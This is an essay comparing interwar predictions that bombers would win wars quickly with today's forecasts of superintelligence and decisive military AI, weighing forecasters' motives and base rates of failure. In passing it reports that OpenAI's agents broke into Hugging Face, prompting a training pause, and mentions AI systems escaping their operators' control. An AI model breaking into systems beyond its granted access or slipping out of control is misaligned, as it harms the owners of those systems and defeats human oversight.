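### Why the RAF needed bombing to be decisive

The RAF's leaders could not be sure that their new service would survive the peace, because the army and the navy both wanted their aircraft back. The case for a separate air force with its own commanders and budget was much stronger if aircraft could win a war by themselves than if they mainly scouted for soldiers and ships. Biddle (2002), in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*, argues that the RAF survived by claiming that modern cities and economies were fragile, a claim that rested more on assertion than on established fact.

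In 1923 a government committee under Lord Salisbury confirmed the RAF as an equal of the army and navy. *Biplanes and Bombsights* (Williams 1999), a study of British bombing in the First World War, argues that the committee had accepted an exaggerated idea of what bombers could do.

### Trenchard's ratio of twenty to one

From June 1918 Trenchard commanded the Independent Force, a group of British squadrons in France tasked with bombing Germany. In his final dispatch, dated 1 January 1919, he compared bombing's effect on morale with the physical damage, writing that the moral effect "stands undoubtedly to the material in proportion of 20 to 1". In *#BookReview*, a review of James Pugh's history of the Royal Flying Corps, Venable describes the figure as "seemingly wrought out of thin air".

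Trenchard used the twenty-to-one ratio of moral to material effect to defend his choice of targets. He had spread his raids over as many towns as his crews could reach, so that no town would feel safe, instead of returning to a few factories until he had destroyed them. The ratio was hard to disprove because inspectors had no way to measure fear, though they could count wrecked workshops. Even taken literally, it does not make the campaign look decisive. Williams cites an estimate that Allied bombing in 1918 did damage worth less than 0.1% of Germany's war spending. If the moral effect was worth another twenty times as much, the total was still below 2.1% of that spending.

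Trenchard was less confident in private. He wrote in his diary that the moral effect was very great but faded as people saw how little damage the bombs did. He added that bombing "does not affect the enemy as much as it affects our own people", because it gave British newspapers something to boast about.

Trenchard's own headquarters also wrote the reports that others had to use to judge his campaign. On the night of 16 September 1918, strong winds and engine trouble ruined a long-distance raid. The public communiqué reported good results and seven aircraft not yet located. In his telegram to the Air Ministry that morning, Trenchard had listed eight missing and two wrecked, and had urgently asked for replacements. By his own account, his force dropped about 220 of its 550 tons of bombs on airfields, and German industry was not its main target.

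Pugh argues that Trenchard exaggerated for political reasons while British airmen were becoming more sophisticated in practice. Venable finds this defence incomplete because Pugh does not explain how to tell an airman's rhetoric from his real opinion. Ministers and voters could not tell the two apart either, and they based their expectations on what they heard in public.

### How the Air Ministry edited its own evidence

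After the Armistice, RAF intelligence officers under a Major Paul visited the bombed towns and reported their findings in seven volumes. They usually found much less damage than wartime photographs had suggested. Paul wrote that experience in the Independent Force showed "an invariable tendency to optimism" among the people who reported and estimated results.

The Air Ministry asked the intelligence officer who had supervised its two wartime reports on the bombing's success to summarise this material. His summary appeared in January 1920. Williams compared it with Paul's volumes and concluded that the ministry had edited them heavily to support the case for an independent air force. The ministry printed detailed tables showing that a steelworks at Völklingen had lost 15,803 tons of production in 1918, mainly because of air-raid alarms, but did not mention that this was less than 5% of the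 works' 1913 output.

The ministry's evidence on morale was even weaker. The ministry relied on captured letters and agents' reports, and claimed that panic became widespread once bombs caused casualties. Williams thinks much of this supposed panic was people demanding compensation for damaged property. German managers and officials told the survey teams that raids had hardly affected morale or output. The teams distrusted them, with some reason, since a defeated enemy might not want to admit that bombing had worked.

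The American air service ran a separate survey in 1919, sending twelve teams to 140 towns. Most of the places the teams inspected had been British targets, so the Americans had less reason to flatter the results. They concluded that bombing had not lowered German morale enough to handicap the army, and criticised the British for hitting a target once or twice and moving on. Their report arrived too late to be listed in the index to the service's history of the war, and historians overlooked it until 1974.

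### The American campaign for a separate air force

American airmen belonged to the army throughout the interwar period and wanted a separate service. Mitchell's public and insubordinate campaign for one ended his career. Trimble (2018) writes in *Air Force Strategic Bombing and Its Counterpoints* that the Air Corps found strategic bombing convincing as a strategy and "very useful as a narrative" when money was short and aviation fascinated the public.

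The leading instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School became known as the Bomber Mafia because they treated fighters and reconnaissance as secondary. One of them, Kenneth Walker, taught that a well-planned and well-flown attack could not be stopped. Claire Chennault, who ran the course on fighters, and George Kenney, an expert on attacking ground forces, lost influence. Most of the officers who later commanded American air forces in the Second World War studied at the school in the 1930s.

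The instructors used history selectively. Harold George told the class of 1936 that they were not concerned with the past war, then argued that Germany had lost it because its people had crumbled. Fairchild spent almost a tenth of one lecture reading aloud from the British official history of the air war. Williams considers the history's praise of the bombing unreliable. The Americans' more critical survey had been forgotten in their own service's records.

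The school's graduates stayed confident even after wartime evidence had begun to contradict them. In December 1939 the Germans shot down 12 of 22 British bombers on a raid against Wilhelmshaven. Ira Eaker, who commanded the American bombers in Britain, still expected well-flown formations to lose 5% or less on each mission. According to Trimble, the high command recognized that it badly needed long-range escorts in the autumn of 1943, after the losses over Schweinfurt.

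### Biddle's explanation of the errors

Biddle does not think the airmen were mostly lying. She draws on cognitive psychology to explain how sincere people misread evidence. They fit new facts to what they already believe, give vivid personal experiences more weight than statistics, and avoid reopening a painful decision. They also often see "what it is in our interest to see", usually without noticing.

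This affected what both air forces learned between the wars. They ran exercises and field trials under rules based on the assumption that bombers were powerful and the people beneath them fragile, so the results confirmed the assumption. They also watched the Spanish Civil War but largely dismissed its inconvenient lessons, arguing that it was not a war between first-class powers. Venable notes that at least one instructor at the Tactical School, Frederick Hopkins, did look for lessons in Spain.

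Neither air force studied closely how crews would find their targets or how bombing would make a government surrender. These were the weakest steps in the forecast, and a disappointing answer would have threatened the case for an independent service. Some of the research would have required few resources, as Butt's 1941 study of bombing photographs showed. The RAF could have tested navigation in peacetime by sending crews to find unfamiliar British towns at night and checking where they had been.

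Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, doubted Butt's findings even though they were based on photographs. He argued that such poor accuracy could not have produced "the damage which is known to have been achieved", but his evidence for that damage came largely from the crews' own reports.

### Disarmers and rearmers used the same forecast

Both the RAF and people who wanted to limit bombers claimed that bombers could not be stopped. If the RAF alone had said so, people might have discounted the claim as a bid for money. Baldwin made his 1932 speech in a debate on disarmament. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) notes that advocates of air power later used his words to promote bombers, although he had been calling for tight limits on them. He wanted to abolish air forces if possible, and to control civil aviation so that nobody could convert airliners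 into bombers.

In Airminded's *It's that quote again — II*, Holman traces the slogan through British newspapers and shows that people used it to argue both for and against more aircraft. The papers quoted it less often than its later fame suggests. In 1932 the pacifist doctor Hilda Clark used it in an article for a local paper. In July 1934, when the government proposed to expand the RAF, Labour's leader in the Lords quoted it to argue that more aircraft would protect nobody. Baldwin answered that some bombers would always get through, but that a strong air force might make an attacker doubt whether a raid was worthwhile. A Scottish newspaper accepted that bombers could not be stopped and concluded that Britain needed enough aircraft to retaliate.

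The forecast also helped supporters of an international air force make their case. If no nation could defend itself against bombers, it seemed safer to put the bombers under a common authority. France proposed in 1932 to place heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations, and the Welsh politician David Davies founded a society that campaigned for an international police force with its own aircraft.

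Most of these people had no separate evidence, so their agreement was less independent than it looked. They drew on the raids of 1917–18 and on what airmen had told them, then argued about what to do about bombing. Pacifists had no more reason than air marshals to find out whether fighters could stop bombers. The army and navy did, because they competed with the RAF for money, but the Air Ministry controlled most of the records.

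### Churchill's complaint and the Munich agreement

In late September 1941 Portal asked Churchill for 4,000 heavy bombers to break German morale. Churchill was sceptical, and Portal reminded him that his own strategy had relied on bombing. Churchill complained in his October reply that before the war "we were greatly misled by the pictures" the Air Staff had painted of air attack. Britain had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000 of them.

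Churchill had made some of those predictions himself. In 1934 he warned Parliament that bombing would drive large numbers of people out of London, which supported his case for rearmament. By 1941 he was arguing against an expensive request, and the failure of that forecast helped his case. Even so, his argument was sound. He also warned Portal that German war industry might keep working even if bombing made every German town largely uninhabitable.

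He also charged that the exaggerated forecast had "played a definite part in the desertion of Czecho-Slovakia" in 1938, when Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take part of the country. Biddle agrees that the RAF's claims deterred Britain itself. British leaders assumed that Germany had built its air force for independent attacks on cities, but Germany had built it mainly to support its army.

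It is harder to say how much this fear changed the outcome. Neville Chamberlain's government had other reasons to avoid war, including a small army, hesitant allies and a public that remembered the trenches. Ministers who had already decided against fighting could also cite the bomber as a respectable excuse. And Britain's air defences were weak that September, so even a minister with an accurate forecast of German bombing might have wanted to wait.

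The same fear helped justify shelters, the evacuation of children, radar and new fighters, and some of these measures later proved the exaggerated forecast wrong. Biddle finds it ironic that British air defence was in much better shape than Bomber Command in 1939, although the RAF had said far less in public about air defence. Only the forecast's warning of danger was useful, because anyone who took literally the claim that no defence was possible had no reason to buy fighters.

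### Who benefits from which forecast about AI

Forecasts about AI also serve many interests. The table lists the forecast that would most help each group and the evidence that group has the least reason to look for. Some members of every group disagree with the position listed for their group.

| Group | Convenient forecast | What it stands to gain | Evidence it has little reason to seek |
|---|---|---|---|
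| AI companies | AI will soon be extremely powerful, and a careful company can manage it | Investment, recruits and a say in the rules | Whether a pause would be practical |
| Investors in the leading companies | The leader will keep its lead | Higher share prices | How cheaply rivals can catch up |
| Safety groups | Superintelligence is close and hard to control | Donations and political influence | Cases where ordinary safeguards were enough |
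| Defence officials | A rival's AI could defeat the country | Larger budgets | How well cheap countermeasures work |
| Sceptics | Progress or its effects will be slow | Reputation and, for some businesses, lighter rules | How the newest models perform at their best |

As in the 1930s, groups that want opposite policies share a premise. A company seeking investment, a campaigner seeking a ban and a general seeking funding can all use the prediction that superintelligence is near. Their agreement is weak evidence for it if they all rely on the same few measurements, many of which the AI companies produce.

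In December 2025 James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that predicting superintelligence is a bid for power. He describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes him calling the idea "a quasi-political forecast" with little basis in scientific consensus. He fears that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable will stop asking whether anyone should build it and will leave the decision to a small group of technologists.

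O'Sullivan is right that claiming inevitability is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building AI. He is less persuasive about where the forecast came from, because many people who expect superintelligence work outside the AI companies and want to stop them. We also can't determine how fast AI is improving by studying who benefits from the forecast, and AI has improved rapidly since he wrote.

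Security experts have their own interests. The researchers at or near Los Alamos who warned that AI might expose submarines also recommended developing more ways to retaliate, which would mean more work for weapons laboratories. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the security scholar Lindsay (2025) doubts the excitement about artificial general intelligence and says that its intensity makes him suspicious, but excitement is weak evidence either way. His point about definitions is stronger. They range from doing economically useful work to being a new form of life, so a forecaster who can switch between them afterwards can hardly be wrong.

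### The companies' request for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discouraged any one company from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to help build those tools (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

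Critics suspected the letter was hype or an attempt to shape the rules. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he simply agrees with the letter and believes the signatories he knows are sincere.

 Sincerity does not settle the matter, though, because most of the interwar airmen were sincere too.

The letter also claims that none of the companies can easily slow down alone, a claim that suits them. But OpenAI has done so at least briefly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company paused its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

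In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that his support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain). He expected coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", in which case Anthropic risked little commercially by calling for it.

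Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators working inside the company would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, many would eventually apply for a job there. Trenchard's headquarters had similar influence over the evidence about its own raids.

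*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) answers part of this criticism by proposing that the law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Such a law would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators, but the company could still be the one hiring them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules but small ones cannot. A compliance cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. The argument is strong if the rules cover small developers, but much weaker if they cover only the few companies that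 train the most powerful models. Sacks made his career investing in start-ups, so his forecast of who would suffer is not impartial either.

One of Amodei's proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. If every company had to wait, a leader three months ahead would stay three months ahead, but each month of that lead would be worth less because progress would be slower. The proposal is therefore a poor example of either self-sacrifice or regulatory capture.

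The claim that most clearly serves Anthropic's interests is that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) rejects it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a safety group. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Neither side can cite a serious attempt at such a deal, and a company that profits from continuing development has little reason to fund research into how one might work.

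### What a motive can and cannot show

A speaker's motive does not make a claim false. Suppose you think a new weapon has a 30% chance of being decisive. An air force that needs the weapon would call it decisive 95% of the time if it were, and 90% of the time if it were not. Hearing the air force say so should raise your estimate only to 31%, because it would very likely say so either way.

Now suppose the claim would hurt the speaker, and that they would make it 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Hearing it should raise your estimate of the chance that it is true from 30% to 81%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a claim from someone who stands to gain by it is mostly a reason to look for other evidence.

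Forecasters' motives are more useful for predicting which evidence will be missing. The RAF had little reason to test navigation and did not test it properly. AI companies hold the data needed to estimate the returns to AI research, but they have commercial reasons to keep it private. Sceptics can avoid embarrassment by testing old models, and safety groups can avoid it by studying only failures. Governments that want the missing evidence will probably have to pay for it, as the United States did when it put civilians in charge of its bombing survey in 1944.

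### Claims that cost the speaker something

Some of what the companies say does run against their interests. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying a new AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have no reason to add either condition. But supporting a law places little burden on a company until Congress passes it, and VandeHei and Allen point out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

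Amodei says that Anthropic recently postponed releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Such delays are a bigger sacrifice than writing an essay, so they are better evidence of concern, although outsiders can't tell whether the company had other reasons for them. The warnings may also have hurt the companies politically. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington increasingly sees AI leaders as a political liability.

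OpenAI's figures on its own agents are useful for the same reason. They include how often the agents fail, which a company that wanted only to impress investors would not have published.

People outside the companies also make admissions that count against their own positions. Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, which weakens the simplest case against Amodei. Mowshowitz, who fears that superintelligence could kill everyone, concedes that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems.

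## How much one historical case can say about AI

In 2013, Holman, the historian of the knock-out blow, compared the bomber forecasters with believers in superhuman AI. In *Douhet and the Singularity*, a post on his blog Airminded, he called Douhet and like-minded writers "military mini-singularitarians". The Singularity is a predicted time when accelerating technology, especially AI, changes human life beyond recognition.

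### Holman's comparison with the Singularity

Holman starts from the phrase "ahistorical historicism", which the historian Thomas Hippler applied to Douhet in *Bombing the People* (2013). Douhet was ahistorical in believing that aircraft had changed everything, so earlier wars had nothing to teach. He was historicist in believing that the nature of the aeroplane would determine how all later wars developed. But even someone who considers the past irrelevant needs evidence, and all the available evidence comes from the past.

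In 1917 the aviation writers Claude Grahame-White and Harry Harper wrote that the air war then being fought offered "little or no guide" to the next one. Twenty years later, Frank Morison devoted three-quarters of a book to the First World War raids on London and Paris, then argued that they gave only a hint of what was coming. He calculated that bombers flying at 250 miles an hour would reach central London 13 minutes after crossing the south coast at Beachy Head. He was right about the speed, but within a couple of years Beachy Head had a radar station that could detect bombers before they reached the coast.

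Holman thought Kurzweil and others reasoned the same way. They extrapolated from processor speeds and lengthening lifespans to a future of uploaded minds and immortality, and he judged them "just as likely to be right" as the prophets of air power.

A person can believe without contradiction that one trend will continue and that it will make other experience obsolete. Brodie reasoned this way in 1946, when he used Britain's success against flying bombs to explain why similar success would not be enough against atomic bombs. His argument was sound, so this reasoning alone does not separate bad forecasts from good ones. Morison went wrong because he extrapolated bomber speed when the outcome also depended on detection and fighters.

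AI has also advanced much further since 2013 than Holman's comparison suggests. AI agents can now complete some research tasks that take a person hours, and can break into a simulated company network that nobody is defending. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reports that Kurzweil still expects a breakthrough in AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. The earlier date is close to Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

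Kurzweil's other forecasts have done less well. *Assessing Kurzweil* found that no more than half of his predictions for 2009 were correct, although he had claimed that 102 out of 108 were. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that Kurzweil's false predictions for 2019 outnumbered his true ones by almost three to one. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, describes a Kurzweil forecast that still puts the end of ageing about a decade away. Holman's comparison was therefore a fair warning about Kurzweil's boldness, but a poor guide to how far AI would progress.

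### What a single failure proves

Suppose someone knows nothing about how often forecasts of decisive weapons fail. Every failure rate between 0 and 100% then seems equally likely, and the average is 1/2. A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace updates this average as cases come in:

expected failure rate = (failures + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The table shows how the answer depends on what counts as a case and how the person classifies it.

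| Cases counted | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Bombers, as a failure | 2/3 |
| Bombers as a failure, the atomic bomb as a success | 1/2 |
| Bombers in Britain, Germany and Japan, as three failures | 4/5 |
| Bombers, as a success | 1/3 |

The failure of the bomber forecast raises the expected failure rate from 1/2 to 2/3, and counting the atomic bomb as a success returns it to 1/2. Since Japan was already close to defeat in August 1945, someone might count the atomic bomb as half a success and half a failure, which gives 5/8. With the bomber forecast alone, the formula gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between 22% and 97%.

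The figure of 4/5 exaggerates the evidence. The campaigns against Britain, Germany and Japan took place in the same war, with similar aircraft and related theories, so they are not three independent tests. The formula also assumes complete ignorance at the start. Someone who already knew of ten failures and ten successes would move only from 50% to 52% after counting the bombers as one more failure.

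There is also a case for counting the bomber forecasts as a success. In the Berggruen Institute's *To Understand the Future of Cyber Power*, Matthew Dallek writes that many predictions from after the First World War "proved prescient", and points to the destruction of cities from Guernica to Hiroshima. But he concludes that no single technology, including cyberwarfare, is likely to decide future wars. The forecasters were right that aircraft would destroy cities but wrong that this would end a major war within weeks, so whether they succeeded depends on which prediction is being judged.

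The bomber case is more useful for showing how a forecast can fail than for estimating how often forecasts fail. One example is enough to show that experts can go badly wrong by applying a casualty rate from a few raids to a huge campaign. Judging whether an AI forecaster has made a similar mistake requires examining that forecaster's own data.

### Choosing which forecasts to compare

More cases would improve the estimate only if they weren't chosen for how they turned out. Failures are easier to remember because they make good stories, whereas correct forecasts often seem obvious afterwards. If half of all forecasts fail, but people remember four-fifths of the failures and only two-fifths of the successes, two-thirds of the forecasts they remember will be failures. That bias alone would raise the apparent failure rate from one-half to two-thirds, as much as the bomber case does in Laplace's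 formula.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, sorts its entries into predictions that have failed and predictions that are still open. It has no category for predictions that came true, so nobody could use it to calculate a success rate. One entry is Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, when it actually took 39. Their forecast was useless for planning for 1968, but it was better than a forecast that computers would never win.

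Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by working with a research group to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their novels rather than for accurate forecasts. Most of the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Of the 389 unambiguous predictions, 171 (44%) were correct.

For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten US Army scientists assess 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. They also describe earlier studies, two of which appear in the table.

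| Forecasts | What counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Military technology for 2020 | A system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use somewhere | 76% |
| Computers and communications in 2000, forecast in 1967 | A reviewer judged the forecast correct | About 80% |
| Technologies at least 11 years ahead | The event happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
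| Predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Scorers judged the prediction correct | 44% |

Much of the difference comes from the standard for success. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology was ready, not whether it changed the outcome of a war. By that standard, the bomber forecasters would have scored well, because large, fast bombers with heavy loads did appear. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that forecasters had missed, so a similar study of forecasts from the 1920s would have left out radar.

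Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technology averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. This is some reason to trust forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but no reason to trust forecasts of what a government could achieve with it.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, considers the three novelists' results acceptable because many of their predictions were difficult, though he admits that there is no clear benchmark. The writer Dan Luu disagreed in an analysis of past predictions, and *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his verdict as "quite bad". Whether a 44% success rate is good depends on how difficult the predictions were, since it would be excellent for surprising inventions but terrible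 for something as certain as tomorrow's sunrise.

### How often technologies jump ahead

Forecasts of a very fast takeoff depend partly on whether a technology can suddenly move far ahead of its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it was. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

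Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear break from the earlier trend in which technology jumped ahead by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused these jumps. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32% as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

One of the ten events was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, made in a modified bomber in 1919. It put the speed at which a weapon could be carried across the ocean 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aircraft had been getting faster for years without a sudden jump, but their speed counted toward this record only once they had the range to cross. AI could produce a similar jump if its abilities improved steadily but became useful for a task only when it could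 do all of it. Despite the 1919 jump, no air force bombed cities across the Atlantic in the next war.

Nuclear weapons caused another jump in energy per weight of explosive, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Grace found no jumps in the three measures closest to overall value, although these were also the hardest to assess. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, showed no jump of more than ten years. The chess data end in 2018 and the image recognition data in 2012, so they provide little evidence about current systems.

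*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by Nuño Sempere, starts instead with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind. Twelve of them, or 24%, seemed to have had a big jump. Sempere guessed that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%. Changing how technologies were selected thus cut the rate from 32% to 8%. For AI, he raised the estimate to perhaps 30% and acknowledged having no principled method for the adjustment.

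A commenter on Sempere's post objected that progress can look smooth to the people developing a technology and still surprise everyone else. European ships, for example, improved gradually but still surprised the Aztecs. Steady AI progress inside a few companies could likewise give other governments little time to react. However, the studies count leaps in technology, which do not necessarily give anyone lasting dominance.

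### How AI differs from bombers

AI may speed up AI research, whereas air fleets grew only as fast as people could design and build aircraft. The bomber case is therefore less relevant to how fast AI capabilities can grow. This difference does not reverse the lesson about a capability's effects, because a government would still have to turn better software into power over an opponent, and the opponent might use AI to adapt.

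AI also has many more uses than a bomber. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) compares AI with electricity, which it calls a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, gains a wide variety of uses across the economy, and brings most of its benefits when people adapt other technologies to use it. The paper excludes aircraft from this category because aircraft engines have too few kinds of use.

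People once expected electricity to win wars too. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would devastate everything for hundreds of miles. No such weapon appeared, but electricity changed how armed forces communicated, aimed their guns and manufactured equipment. Experts failed to foresee some of these uses. Bradley Fiske, a leader in electrifying the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

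These changes took decades. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but they had their full effect on American manufacturing only in the 1920s, after factories had reorganised around electric motors. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows a similar path from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its most important military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

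They also argue that a general-purpose technology favours countries with many engineers and a strong civilian industry. Before the First World War, Russia had submarines roughly as good as Britain's but far worse electrical communications. In 1914 the Germans could read Russian marching orders at Tannenberg, where they took about 100,000 prisoners. A shortage of engineers or a weak civilian industry could likewise hold back a rival that copied an AI model.

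If AI is like electricity, the bomber is a poor model for it, but both histories suggest that military effects come more slowly than enthusiasts expect. They differ on how large those effects eventually become, since bombers achieved less than the forecasters of a knock-out blow predicted, while electricity changed almost every part of warfare. The comparison with electricity also makes slow dominance more plausible than a sudden victory, because an advantage that rests on a whole economy is hard to copy.

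Ding and Dafoe's timetable, like a forecast based only on bombers, relies on a single case, and they acknowledge that this limits how far it applies. Much of the delay with electricity came from redesigning factories and training electricians, and AI might do some of the equivalent work itself. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that organisations are not always cautious about AI. It cites a social media company that released an untested update of its chatbot, which praised itself as "MechaHitler", and notes that millions of people kept trusting the chatbot's answers. But updating a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a navy, so the example may not show how quickly armed forces would adopt AI.

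A narrow use can also matter long before a technology has spread widely. In Ding and Dafoe's account, military electrification accelerated around the Second World War. But by 1917, British codebreakers had exposed the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German message that helped bring the United States into the First World War. Even if the average delay for AI is long, an early success in codebreaking or cyberattack would still be possible.

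AI systems may also act on their own, which neither bombers nor electric motors could do. If a country lost control of its own system, a forecast that it would dominate the rest could fail, and a forecast of catastrophe could come true without anybody winning. So the failure of the knock-out blow prediction is no reason to expect AI to be safe.

Some AI executives take this danger seriously. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Altman said he had "not super-high" confidence that nothing would go wrong for people if AI were left to improve itself fully.

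### Five questions for a forecast of a decisive capability

Because each of these differences affects a different step, a forecaster can learn more by checking the steps separately than by arguing over whether AI is like a bomber. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a similar approach on five famous cases, including arguments by the AI critics Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. The bomber forecasts suggest five questions:

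1. What did people actually measure, and how far does the forecast go beyond it?
2. Did they test the capability against an opponent who adapts?
3. How does the capability become an effect, such as an enemy's surrender?
4. How fast must all this happen for the forecast to come true?
5. What result, by what date, would count against the forecast?

A forecaster might claim that a country with the best AI could defeat a rival through cyberattack. The AI Security Institute tested only whether a model could break into one simulated network without active defenders, so it remains open whether such an attack would work against a rival that was defending itself. The forecaster would also have to explain how breaking into many networks would make a government give in or prevent it from fighting back. The simulated attack took hours, but the damage from a real one would have to last longer than the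 rival needed to restore its systems or retaliate. Repeated tests against alert defenders would make the claim much stronger if the attacks succeeded and weaker if they failed.

Forecasters often don't say what would prove them wrong. Altman said in December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", but Sanders notes that the Singularity has no agreed threshold or date. Sceptics can be just as vague. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) republishes a review of Kurzweil's book from 2005 under the line that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. This joke about an ever-receding date does not specify what AI would have to do to prove Quiggin wrong.

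The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a better example on 1 January 2018, when he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his yearly reviews of those predictions. Forecasters who think AI will be decisive could likewise name a year by which they expect it to regularly defeat an active cyber defence, and sceptics could say whether such a result would change their minds.
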